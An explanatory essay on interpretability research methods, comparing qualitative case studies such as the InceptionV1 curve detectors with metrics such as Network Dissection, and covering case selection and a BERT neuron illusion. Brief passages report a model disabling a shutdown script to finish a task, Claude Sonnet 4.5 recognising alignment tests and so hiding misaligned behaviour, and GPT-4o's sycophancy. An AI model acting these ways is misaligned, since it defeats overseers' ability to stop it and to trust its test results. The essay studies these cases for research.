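# Qualitative case studies in neural network interpretability, and how they differ from metric-based evaluation

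## What a case study is and what a metric is

Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside a trained neural network. It is needed because nobody writes the program that such a network runs. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, training sets a very large number of numerical weights, and in almost all cases nobody can say how the result works. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the usual approach as reverse engineering, which means breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis.

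In a case study, researchers examine one or a few parts of a network closely and argue for an account in words of what they do and how. With a metric, researchers define a score in advance and compute it the same way for every part, method or explanation they want to compare. They can use either approach to answer whether a particular unit in an image classifier detects curves, but the two answers will look very different.

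### Parts of a network, and tools for studying them

The classifier in this example is InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which sorts photographs into categories. It consists of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and researchers say that the neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. In an image network, a neuron repeats this calculation at every position in the picture, so it produces a map of activations. Many papers write "unit" instead of "neuron". This example concerns unit 3b:379, which is number 379 in an early layer named mixed3b.

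A feature is a property of the input that the network supposedly represents, such as the presence of a curve. Features and neurons need not match one to one. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they call such neurons polysemantic. A feature can also be spread across many neurons, so researchers often look for features as directions in a space where each neuron in a layer is one axis. A direction in this space is a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions, and a single neuron is a direction along one axis.

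Features joined by weights form a circuit. For example, the curve units in mixed3b get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers and feed later units that respond to circles and spirals.

When single neurons make poor sense, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers another way of cutting up the layer. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's list of activations $x$ as

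$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x)$ is how active that direction is on the given input, and $b$ is a constant. A penalty during training pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero on any one input, in the hope that each of the few left over stands for one recognisable thing. The units of the autoencoder go by the name of latents. Whether a latent deserves to count as a feature is a further claim, which somebody has to support. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the early layers of this same network. The known curve neurons in mixed3b leave gaps at certain orientations, and Gorton found latents that respond to curves at several of the missing angles.

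The obvious way to find out what makes a unit fire is to run the network over a dataset and look at the images that activate the unit most, called its top-activating examples. These can mislead, because photographs also contain things that merely accompany the cause of the activation. Many of the top-activating examples for 3b:379 are photographs of clocks, which might suggest that the unit detects clocks. Feature visualisation helps with this problem. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explains how a researcher starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation, so that the final image contains what actually raised it. For 3b:379, that image shows a curve and no clock. The technique usually yields one extreme example, which gives little information about moderate activations. Without constraints on the image, it also produces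 high-frequency noise that activates the unit but never occurs in real pictures.

Looking at images leaves open what the rest of the network does with the unit. For that, researchers change the activation and watch the output. Ablation overwrites the activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average, because zero has no special meaning for a neuron. Activation patching is more selective, since it overwrites the activation with one saved from a different run. Their example is a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher

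1. runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations,
2. runs it on the Colosseum sentence, with one component's activation replaced by the saved one,
3. checks whether the answer has moved from Rome towards Paris, and
4. repeats this for the other components.

The two sentences differ only in the landmark, so a shift points to a component that deals with the landmark. Ablation could also spoil the answer if the component only helps the model with English or with statements about places in general. An equivalent test for 3b:379 might use two drawings that differ only in whether a line bends or runs straight.

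### What a case study returns

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, expected to need a week to understand the family of ten curve neurons in mixed3b, and spent months. Their answer to the question about 3b:379 is a claim in words. They divide it up, because they think people who argue over whether a neuron "detects" something often have different claims in mind:

- Causality: curves themselves make the unit fire, and not some other thing that tends to appear alongside curves.
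- Generality: the unit responds to curves of many radii, colours and textures.
- Purity: it has no meaningful second job.
- Family: the ten units together cover every orientation.

A reader can accept some of these claims and doubt others. Purity is the obvious one to doubt, since researchers could always have missed a rare second use, as Olah and colleagues concede.

The evidence for the claim includes optimised images, photographs at every strength of activation, artificial drawings, rotated photographs, the weights leading into the unit and the later units that use it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) also built a replica by setting the weights of an artificial network by hand, and its neurons respond to drawn curves much as those in the trained network do. No single test is conclusive, but the argument is that so many different tests would be unlikely to agree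 if the claim were badly wrong.

Much of this work is measurement. The unit fires in 11% of cases across the dataset, and the most effective drawings raise its activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into four groups, from clear curves to curves facing the wrong way, without seeing the activations. The team then compared his labels with the unit's activations. The study is qualitative, despite these numbers, because its claim isn't judged by a single score chosen beforehand.

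*Curve Detectors* illustrates the difference. A natural score for a detector is the share of all curves it catches, and neuron 3b:379 would have scored badly. Strong activations are so rare that, when the team projected the hand labels onto the whole dataset, most of the images counted as curves fell in the range where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, and left out the usual precision-recall plot. Instead, they used a measure that weights each activation by its size as well as its frequency, on which curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the total. This is sensible, since a barely active neuron passes little on to the next layer. But a sceptic may object that the team replaced an unflattering measure with a more favourable one. Readers have to judge whether the switch was right, whereas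 a metric fixed in advance would have prevented it.

Describing a unit also takes judgement. Unit 4a:406, one layer further on, looks like a curve detector with some odd extra responses, but the photographs show the tops of cups and pans at an angle. The team decided that "tilted circle detector" was a better description, and they cite the unit as an example of how subjective interpretability can be.

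### What a metric returns

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the general form of a metric for this kind of question. The metric takes a unit, a dataset and a description in words, and returns one number, which is higher for a better description. They fit 19 earlier studies into that form.

One of the best-known interpretability metrics comes from *Network Dissection*, in which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled Broden, a dataset that labels most concepts pixel by pixel. For each unit, they find the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the dataset. They mark the regions of every image where the unit is above that level and compare them with the regions that carry a given label. The score is the area of overlap between the two sets of regions, divided by the area of their union.

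As an invented example, suppose annotators marked 1,000 pixels as belonging to curves, and the unit was above its level on 600 pixels, 400 of which lay on marked curves. The two regions together cover 1,200 pixels, so the score is 400/1,200, or 0.33. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if it scores above 0.04, so this one easily counts. They report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable.

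The unit then scores 0.33 as a curve detector. This score doesn't capture the radius or orientation of the curves the unit detects, or whether the unit has other uses, but it can be compared with the score of every other unit tested the same way. Bau and colleagues used such scores to test whether individual neurons match concepts better than random mixtures of neurons do. They replaced the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, with 256 random mixtures of those units, without losing any information. The number of distinct concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. A close study of ten neurons could not have produced this result, which required running the same test on the whole layer before and after the change.

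The metric is poorly suited to 3b:379, however, because Broden's labels cover scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours, but not simple shapes such as arcs. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit scores poorly if its concept is missing from the data. Even a perfect curve detector would probably get only a weak match to some texture or object, and a reader could not tell why from the score. Their check with human raters is consistent with this concern. Among the AlexNet units that people could interpret, raters accepted the metric's label for 71% in the fifth convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where Broden's colours and textures often included no suitable label.

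A high score can also mislead. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that a unit's overlap with a concept does not show that the network uses the unit for that concept. Testing whether it does requires an ablation.

| | Case study (3b:379) | Metric (*Network Dissection*) |
|---|---|---|
| What is sampled | One unit and its family, picked because curves are easy to draw and the layer is close to the input; photographs at all activation levels, plus drawings made for the purpose | Every unit in a layer, on one fixed set of labelled images |
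| Who judges | The researchers, and then readers who look at the same evidence | The people who labelled the images; a formula does the rest |
| What is fixed in advance | Little beyond the question; tests and measures can change along the way | Images, concepts, activation level, formula and cut-off |
| What can be compared | Different kinds of evidence about the same unit | Units, layers, networks and training methods |
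| What an error looks like | A convincing description that fits the images examined and fails on others, or fails to match what the network does with the unit | An ordinary-looking number: low because the concept has no label, or high for a unit that the network does not use that way |

### Where the practice came from

Researchers used methods from brain science to study single units before anyone spoke of circuits. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, for instance, describes showing an image classifier 362 shapes from earlier brain research and characterising its units one by one, as an electrophysiologist would characterise living neurons.

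*Zoom In*, published in the online journal Distill in March 2020, turned this sort of work into a research programme. It opened the series of articles to which *Curve Detectors* belongs. Olah and his co-authors, then all at OpenAI, observed that the field had no agreed way of judging its results. Researchers with a background in deep learning tended to want benchmarks, and those from human-computer interaction tended to want user studies. The essay proposed natural science as a third model. Researchers would study a network empirically, much as biologists study an organism, and make claims about it that could turn out false. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights. Olah and his co-authors acknowledged that a claim about a small circuit covers far less than a claim about the whole network's behaviour.

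They also acknowledged that much remained unproven. They described the evidence for the essay's claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks as anecdotal. They knew that colleagues might dismiss the work as too qualitative to be science, and replied that the discovery of cells under the microscope had also been a qualitative result.

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn argue that qualitative results deserve the same standing as quantitative ones in a field as young as interpretability. They grant that the line between the two can be blurry, and that researchers can very easily fool themselves with qualitative work.

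## Choosing between a case study and a metric

Olah and Jermyn object to trusting a score before anyone knows what it measures. They still expect interpretability to become more quantitative as it matures, and they think qualitative work helps researchers find the right things to measure. Their arguments about whether scores mislead carry more weight than their explanations of why researchers use scores anyway.

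### The case against early scores

A summary statistic discards most of the data. To illustrate this, Olah and Jermyn use Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. Each has eleven points. In all four, x averages 9 and y averages 7.50, the standard deviations are about 3.32 and 2.03, the correlation is 0.82, and the best-fitting line is y = 3 + 0.5x. Three of the datasets share their x values:

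| x | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y in dataset I | 4.26 | 5.68 | 7.24 | 4.82 | 6.95 | 8.81 | 8.04 | 8.33 | 10.84 | 7.58 | 9.96 |
| y in dataset II | 3.10 | 4.74 | 6.13 | 7.26 | 8.14 | 8.77 | 9.14 | 9.26 | 9.13 | 8.74 | 8.10 |
| y in dataset III | 5.39 | 5.73 | 6.08 | 6.42 | 6.77 | 7.11 | 7.46 | 7.81 | 8.15 | 12.74 | 8.84 |

The four datasets look clearly different when plotted. Dataset I is a noisy upward trend, which the fitted line describes fairly well. Dataset II is a smooth arch, so a straight line is the wrong shape for it. In dataset III, ten points lie almost exactly on a flatter line, and the eleventh, at y = 12.74, makes the fitted line steeper. Dataset IV has ten points at x = 8 and one at x = 19, and without that one point the correlation would be undefined.

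Two explanations of neurons can also be equally accurate but make different kinds of errors. In a hypothetical example, two written descriptions, each of a different neuron, correctly predict whether that neuron fires on 90 out of 100 images. The first description misses ten faint curves, while the second misses ten cars because nobody noticed that its neuron also responds to cars. Anyone who edits the second neuron based on its description may unexpectedly change how the network handles cars. Summary statistics similarly misled Olah and Jermyn about a training penalty, which looked good until they inspected the features.

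Anscombe's quartet is a good argument for looking at data, but a weaker one for case studies, because his plots show every point. A researcher who looks only at a neuron's twenty top-activating images discards most of the data, as a summary statistic does, and the remaining sample is biased.

A researcher could add more numbers, but choosing one that reveals a problem requires knowing roughly what problem to expect. For example, the largest distance between any point and the fitted line is 3.24 in dataset III and 1.92 in dataset I, so this number would reveal the outlier in dataset III. In dataset II it is 1.90, almost the same as in dataset I, so the arch would look like ordinary noise.

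Olah and Jermyn think interpretability researchers mostly don't know which quantities to measure yet. In a mature science, experiments often test one theory against another, and researchers can fairly easily find a quantity on which the two disagree. Their counterexample is a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain where the Sun gets its energy. Using measurements to choose among the existing explanations would not have led the physicist to the right one, because nobody had thought of nuclear physics. A single number carries too little information to suggest a new hypothesis, but researchers sometimes find one by looking closely at rich data.

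I find no good reply to this as an argument for *starting* with open-ended study.

There is much less reason to stop after a case study than to start with one. Once the study has produced a hypothesis, the researcher can test it against its rivals. For example, unit 3b:379 could have been detecting either curves or clocks, and with both options known, an optimised image was enough to rule out clocks.

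Olah and Jermyn's remaining arguments explain why scores are popular. Common displays such as line plots need one number per point, and researchers reuse them because everybody can read them. Richer data often needs custom, interactive displays, which take work to build. Scores are also easy to defend, since a paper with standard plots looks scientific even when its results are poor. Olah and Jermyn compare some of this work to cargo-cult science, Richard Feynman's term for research that copies only the outward form of science. A typical example defines a metric and measures it with careful error bars, but never establishes that the metric tracks the property of interest.

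None of this shows that a particular score is wrong. Scores are defensible because readers can recompute them and authors can decide in advance how to calculate them.

### What the critics ask for

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, think the field already relies too much on intuition. They are worried about pictures that highlight the "important" parts of an input, and about studies that attach meanings to single neurons. They argue that such work risks illusory progress and has in some cases caused it. They want hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. For 3b:379, hypotheses of increasing strength might be:

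1. The unit has something to do with curves.
2. The unit fires more strongly for an arc than for a straight line of the same length and contrast.
3. Ablating the whole curve family lowers accuracy on round objects more than ablating ten random units from the same layer.

Almost any result is compatible with statement 1. A set of drawings could refute statement 2, and statement 3 could be false even if statement 2 is true. None of the three statements requires a benchmark, so a case study can meet this standard. A metric can also fall short, because a score of 0.33 can't refute a claim unless someone has specified which scores would count against it.

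*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates the hypotheses in causal and mechanistic work as weakly to moderately falsifiable, which is somewhat better than relying on intuition alone. To use an explanation for debugging, researchers would also need a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success.

Another criticism is that interpretability has no public benchmark that exposes false explanations of a network's internals. Elsewhere in machine learning, researchers can be careless with statistics and still make progress, because a benchmark such as ImageNet accuracy soon exposes a bad idea. A similar benchmark for explanations is hard to build because researchers don't know for certain which algorithm a normally trained test network learned, and a network forced to learn a particular algorithm may not resemble real ones.

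On this view, Olah and Jermyn are right that interpretability can't work as a leaderboard, and its researchers therefore need stricter scientific standards than those in the rest of machine learning. In a well-known warning from neuroscience, researchers applied the field's standard tools to a 6502 microprocessor, whose design is completely known, and got plausible stories that missed how the chip works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends learning from psychology, which responded to its replication crisis with pre-registered hypotheses, greater statistical power and corrections for testing many hypotheses at once. Such corrections are directly relevant to case studies. Someone who searches 10,000 latents for one that fits a story will probably find one, so readers need to know how many the researcher searched.

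Engineers can reasonably set a stricter standard, by which an explanation is good to the extent that someone can use it, for example to find inputs on which the network fails or to fix a fault by editing the network. Until someone has used it this way, "this neuron detects dogs" is only a hypothesis. Hand-picked examples show a method at its best, while anyone who relies on the method for safety cares about its average or worst performance. Many metrics also fall short of this standard. A researcher who evaluates a tool on the quantity it was trained to optimise learns little about its usefulness, and one who invents a new score for each paper can pick a flattering one.

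The engineering standard seems right for claims about tools but too strict for claims about networks, because curve detectors can exist without being useful to anyone. Quite informal analysis also sometimes turns out to be useful later. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the discovery of induction heads (a component of language models discussed below) with leading to better architectures, but concedes that he has no comparable success story for safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and found the causes through free-form analysis, and as far as the public knows, they didn't use circuit analysis.

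### The pragmatic and ambitious programmes

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved towards the engineering position. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main aim and would now judge its work by proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on current models that stand in for a more distant goal. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, presented the change as a way to ground research in results the team can check today.

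The team's main evidence is its own experience with SAEs. For much of 2024 it measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. New designs improved this score, but the team couldn't say how much error was acceptable or what a lower error would make possible. It learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on a few SAE latents would handle unfamiliar data better, which they mostly did not.

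Olah and Jermyn have a very similar complaint about metrics, but they would inspect the features, whereas Google DeepMind would replace the score with a task whose result matters. The Google DeepMind team warns that tasks can mislead too. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

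A proxy task can also be a test of a prediction instead of a benchmark. If a project aims at understanding, the team accepts any non-trivial prediction that follows from the explanation and could turn out false. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They then stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, and the model complied every time. This case study is fairly convincing because the researchers tested their explanation in a way that could have shown it to be wrong.

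Researchers disagree about how early to bring in a task. The Google DeepMind team recommends exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for a task that can validate the result. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic does similar work, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. A reader replying to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* goes further and doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The Google DeepMind team grants that undirected work may produce the most important insights and that some of the field should do it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

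A minor forum post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that judging interpretability against simpler methods favors whatever wins the comparison, whether or not it produces understanding. That seems a real danger if every project faces the same comparison, but less of one if projects about understanding only have to make successful predictions.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defends the older goal of full understanding. He compares such understanding to using a proper debugger after years of adding print statements to a program. An engineer who knows why a safety method works also has some idea of when it will stop working. Gao also supports using metrics. For instance, he proposes replacing a network's activations with ones predicted from written explanations and checking whether the network still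 performs well.

Gao admits that such metrics have flaws, but he thinks these are not yet what holds the field back. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics he can think of, so researchers have to start with weaker ones and move to stronger ones. As a sign of progress, he contrasts a 2022 circuit of over two dozen attention heads with recent circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. He notes that the comparison is not quite fair, because the newer circuits come from models trained to be interpretable. A critic who replied to his post doubts that anyone could hold enough of a network's detail in mind to understand it fully.

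Researchers in the two programmes disagree about what interpretability is for, but much less about method. Both groups allow exploration, and both want a check that doesn't depend on the researcher's own taste. Asking what kind of claim they want to make can help researchers choose that check.

### Four kinds of claim

When the claim is that something exists, one real example is enough, and a metric adds little. A researcher who finds a single unit that responds to curves has shown that the network contains one, even if they picked the best unit out of hundreds. They still have to rule out chance and artefacts of the method, which is easier when the pattern has what Olah and Jermyn call the signal of structure, meaning that it is too complex to be noise.

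However, existence claims tend to turn into broader claims. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, one side cites a "French neuron" in a language model as evidence of structure. The other side replies that the neuron might do something inexplicable that happens to occur only in French text. The dialogue also reveals that the original study used one collection of texts, EuroParl, rather than a broad sample. These objections don't refute the claim that some neuron fires on French text, but showing that it detects French and nothing else requires further evidence about mechanism and frequency.

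A case study is well suited to explaining how a component works, because the answer is an account of parts and their connections. The account should predict what happens after an intervention. It is then useful to measure how much of the component's behavior the account covers, because a correct account can still cover only a small part.

The same dialogue uses induction heads as an example. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier words in a text to later ones. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. Researchers found this algorithm in the weights of some heads, and observed heads that behave this way in models with up to 13 billion parameters. One participant guesses that induction might be less than 1% of an explanation of these heads, on a preferred measure of how much is going on. The estimate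 is 10–20% on another measure, which is calculated by replacing the head with code that does strict induction and checking how much of the performance lost by removing the head comes back.

There is little dispute that induction exists, but how much it explains depends heavily on the measure. The participants also disagree about how much it must explain. One argues that explaining less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance could leave out everything that distinguishes it from GPT-3.5, including the behaviour that matters for safety. Another thinks a share well below 99% is enough.

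A replacement test can also be part of a case study from the start. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* highlights a preliminary experiment on the curve detectors of InceptionV1. Setting them to zero lowered the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and substituting a hand-built version recovered half of the loss. The post treats successful replacement as stronger evidence than almost anything else known about neural networks. It cautions, however, that the sample in this experiment was small and that zeroing neurons may do so much damage that even a crude substitute would recover half of it.

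To find out how common something is, a researcher has to draw cases by a rule that ignores how good they look, and then count how many show it. Chosen examples can't establish this, and adding more of them won't help. Suppose a paper shows ten latents with clear meanings, selected from 10,000. Nearly all the others could be clear too, or all 9,990 could be unintelligible. But if 35 out of 50 randomly drawn latents have clear meanings, the true share is probably between about 56% and 81%. People may still judge each latent by eye, so the count is only as reliable as their judgement.

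A single example can refute a claim about frequency if the claim is absolute. For instance, one photograph of a car that reliably activates a supposed curve detector disproves the claim that it fires only for curves.

**Deciding which of two methods is better** requires a metric, computed on the same cases for both, and usually a simple baseline. Google DeepMind similarly holds that research contributing a method must compare it with baselines, while research contributing understanding mainly has to test predictions. When Anthropic's researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from treating alignment tests as tests, SAEs did not beat a direction in activation space derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. A selection of appealing SAE latents could not have shown this. A case study can still overturn a comparison by showing that the winning method got its score in the wrong way.

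| What you want to claim | Example | What to use | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | "What does this layer do?" | Open exploration, with a date for deciding whether to continue | Reporting the first appealing pattern as a finding |
| Something exists | "This layer has a unit that responds to curves" | A case study of one well-checked example | Adding "only" or "always" without further evidence |
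| How it works | "The unit combines line detectors from earlier layers" | A case study with predictions and interventions, then a measurement of how much the account explains | Testing the account only on the examples that suggested it |
| How common it is | "Most latents have a clear meaning" | A random sample and a count, with human judges if necessary | Counting among examples picked for clarity |
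| Which method is better | "Method A gives clearer latents than method B" | A metric and a simple baseline on the same cases, plus inspection of the results | Comparing the best of A with the average of B |

### Is a poor metric worse than none?

Few people in this debate would reject the table outright, but they disagree about what to do when the right metric doesn't exist, which is most of the time in interpretability. Olah and Jermyn fear that researchers will confidently follow a poor metric in the wrong direction. Gao sees flawed metrics as a normal stage in a healthy field and expects researchers to replace them when they discover the flaws. Leavitt and Morcos fear that unchecked intuition will mislead researchers.

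Evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that poor metrics can mislead badly. Before Anthropic's researchers intervened on the model, their alignment tests found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognising tests. After the researchers partly suppressed this recognition, the rate was about 8%. Without looking inside the model, they might have taken the 0% as good news. But they needed the same tests to find the 8%, so this is a weak argument for having no metric.

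How much harm a poor metric does probably depends on how researchers use it. It is most dangerous as a target. A team that tries a hundred variants and keeps the highest scorer will tend to select one that raises the score without improving the property the metric is meant to measure. This can happen even when scores are far below the metric's maximum, as with Gao's metric. The same metric does less harm as one of several checks, alongside direct inspection of the cases it ranks highest and lowest.

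The need for a metric also depends on the claim. A researcher can show that something exists, and much of how it works, without a score. But showing how common it is, or which method is better at finding it, requires some form of counting, and a paper without any should leave those claims out.

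## Choosing the case and reading the examples

Researchers doing a case study have to choose which neuron, latent or prompt to study, and that choice limits what they can conclude. Political scientists have the same problem when they study one or two countries in depth. In *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, Seawright and Gerring (2008) sort the ways of choosing a case by how the case relates to its population.

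In their running example, they fit a curve that predicts a country's democracy score from its income, and then pick countries by where they lie relative to the curve. A similar method would work for a layer of SAE latents. Suppose a researcher plots how strongly each latent fires against how much ablating it changes the network's output, and finds that latents that fire more strongly generally have larger effects.

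### Typical, extreme and deviant cases

A typical latent lies close to the trend. The researcher already knows the general relationship and studies one such latent to find out how that relationship arises, for instance by tracing which later components use the latent. If they find no plausible mechanism even there, that counts against the general account.

Seawright and Gerring warn that closeness to the trend is a poor test of typicality if the trend itself is wrong. In Anscombe's dataset IV, the lone point at x = 19 looks typical because it lies exactly on the fitted line, but no other point is like it and it alone determines the slope. Cases with this much leverage over a general finding are worth studying to check whether the finding depends on them.

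An extreme case is far from the average on a single property, such as the latent with the largest ablation effect in the layer. In the democracy data, the extreme cases are Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which share the lowest score. Extreme cases suit open-ended exploration because large effects are easier to trace, but they don't represent the population. A unit's top-activating examples are also extreme cases, so they are a reasonable source of hypotheses about the unit but not enough to confirm them.

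Deviant cases are the ones that the general account predicts badly. Singapore was far less democratic than expected for its income, and a deviant latent might fire strongly but have almost no effect when ablated. Researchers usually study such cases to find a factor missing from the account. Perhaps a second latent has the same effect and compensates when the first is ablated. If so, the researcher can check whether other latents that fire strongly but have weak effects also have a duplicate. When the cases are prompts, the deviant one might be about the one landmark that a language model puts in the wrong city after getting fifty others right.

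Gerring's longer list of selection techniques also includes "crucial" cases, which political scientists often divide into most-likely and least-likely cases. In a most-likely case, a theory should hold if it holds anywhere, so a failure damages the theory more than a success supports it. The curve units of InceptionV1 are close to a most-likely case for the idea that single neurons represent recognisable features. Curves are simple and the layer is near the input, so success there is weak evidence about neurons deep in the network. In a least-likely case, the theory is not expected to hold, so a success is strong evidence for it and a failure does little damage. An example might be a latent that supposedly represents sarcasm, tested in a language that is rare in the training data. Researchers should say which kind of case they have before they see the result, because it is tempting to call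 a case "hard" after a success.

Choosing cases at random removes bias, but a handful of random cases can still be badly unrepresentative. Seawright and Gerring simulated this with a property that ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. Across 500 random samples of five cases each, the sample averages had a standard deviation of 0.128, so an average as low as 0.25 or as high as 0.75 would not be very surprising. With 1,000 cases per sample, the standard deviation was 0.009.

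Random choice can still do as well as the alternatives. *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* compared nine methods in simulations of research that estimates causal effects, and simple random sampling was among the three that generally did best. Another was diverse selection, in which researchers deliberately cover the whole range of a property. Seawright and Gerring also think diverse cases probably have the strongest claim to represent a population when the sample is small. A researcher could easily combine the two methods by sorting latents into rare, medium and frequent firers and drawing a few at random from each group.

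### Cases that look clean

Researchers often pick a unit because its top-activating examples have an obvious theme. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, for example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a small language model and examined four latents in detail. These respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits). They call these latents "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", because a simple program can recognise such text. They add that it would be difficult to write such a program for, say, text about fantasy games.

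A case picked this way can't show how common clean latents are, as the previous section explained. It also makes the chosen latent look cleaner than it is. Someone who skims 1,000 latents and keeps the one with the neatest twenty examples has selected partly for luck, and the next twenty examples will probably look messier. A discarded latent that fires on two unrelated topics may also reveal a fault in the autoencoder that readers never hear about.

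On a first reading, researchers also favour whatever they happen to recognise. Several times, Bricken and colleagues found latents that made no sense to them until they looked more closely.

Convenience is still a legitimate reason to choose a case. Seawright and Gerring accept time, expertise and access as reasons, provided the researcher works out afterwards how the case compares with the rest of the population. Bricken and colleagues did this by having a blinded rater separately score a broader set of latents and neurons. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends evaluating on random or complete slices of data and reporting the negative cases. In a single study, a researcher can do a version of this with little extra work by analysing one randomly drawn latent from the same layer alongside the clean one and publishing both.

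### Reading the examples

After choosing a unit, the researcher has to work out what it responds to. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Write down how you chose the unit, which dataset you will use and how you will sample from it.
2. Read some top-activating examples and some weaker ones.
3. Write down a hypothesis, including what would count as an error.
4. Draw new examples and mark each one as fitting the hypothesis or not.
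5. Repeat step 4 on a different kind of data.

Different samples expose different errors:

| Sample | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with the highest activations | What drives the unit hardest | Other uses at lower activations |
| Equal numbers from each band of activation, from weak to strong | The level below which the hypothesis stops working | How often each level occurs |
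| Random inputs on which the unit fires | What the unit usually responds to | Rare but strong responses |
| Inputs that fit the hypothesis, picked without looking at the activation | Cases where the unit should fire and doesn't | Other uses of the unit |

Bricken and colleagues used the second kind of sample for their ratings. They divided the range between zero and the maximum activation into 11 equal bands and sampled evenly from them. They had concluded that earlier work, including their own, relied too much on top examples, and that many neurons with several unrelated uses seem to have just one when a reader looks only at those examples.

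The unit is active on every input in the first three samples, so reading more examples of these kinds will not reveal inputs on which it should be active but isn't. Researchers need the fourth sample to find those inputs.

Researchers have to write down the hypothesis before they see the new examples, because people stretch vague descriptions to fit what they see. Suppose a latent's top examples all come from recipes, and the researcher is thinking only of "cooking". When a chemistry protocol turns up, they may decide that it is a kind of recipe too. If they had written "instructions for preparing food, and no other instructions", the protocol would clearly contradict the hypothesis. They could then change it to "instructions with quantities", but they would need new examples to test that version, because the protocol that led to it can't also confirm it.

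The log should cover every unit the researcher inspected, including those dropped after a brief look. For each unit, it should record the dataset, the sampling rule, the number of examples read, every version of the hypothesis with its date, and the examples that didn't fit. Without the log, nobody can tell later how many latents the researcher examined before the published one.

### One neuron with three meanings

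In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) give the strongest evidence for using more than one dataset. BERT is a language model whose final layer can summarise a sentence as a list of 768 numbers, each of which they treated as the activation of one neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model: questions posted on the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

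In the Quora dataset, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of particular songs. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and were about an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they were about characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

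To find out how general this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences and recorded any pattern they saw. Each set contained the ten sentences with the highest activation for a randomly chosen neuron, the ten with the highest activation along a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators read each set. They knew which collection it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

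| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random sentences produced far fewer patterns than the top sentences did, so the patterns in the top sentences were not just imagined. But they changed with the data, and each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions also produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear theme in the top ten sentences is not evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning.

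The last row of the table shows that reading examples alone can mislead. Annotators reported a pattern in 19 of 58 readings of randomly drawn sentences, or about one in three, counting each annotator's reading separately.

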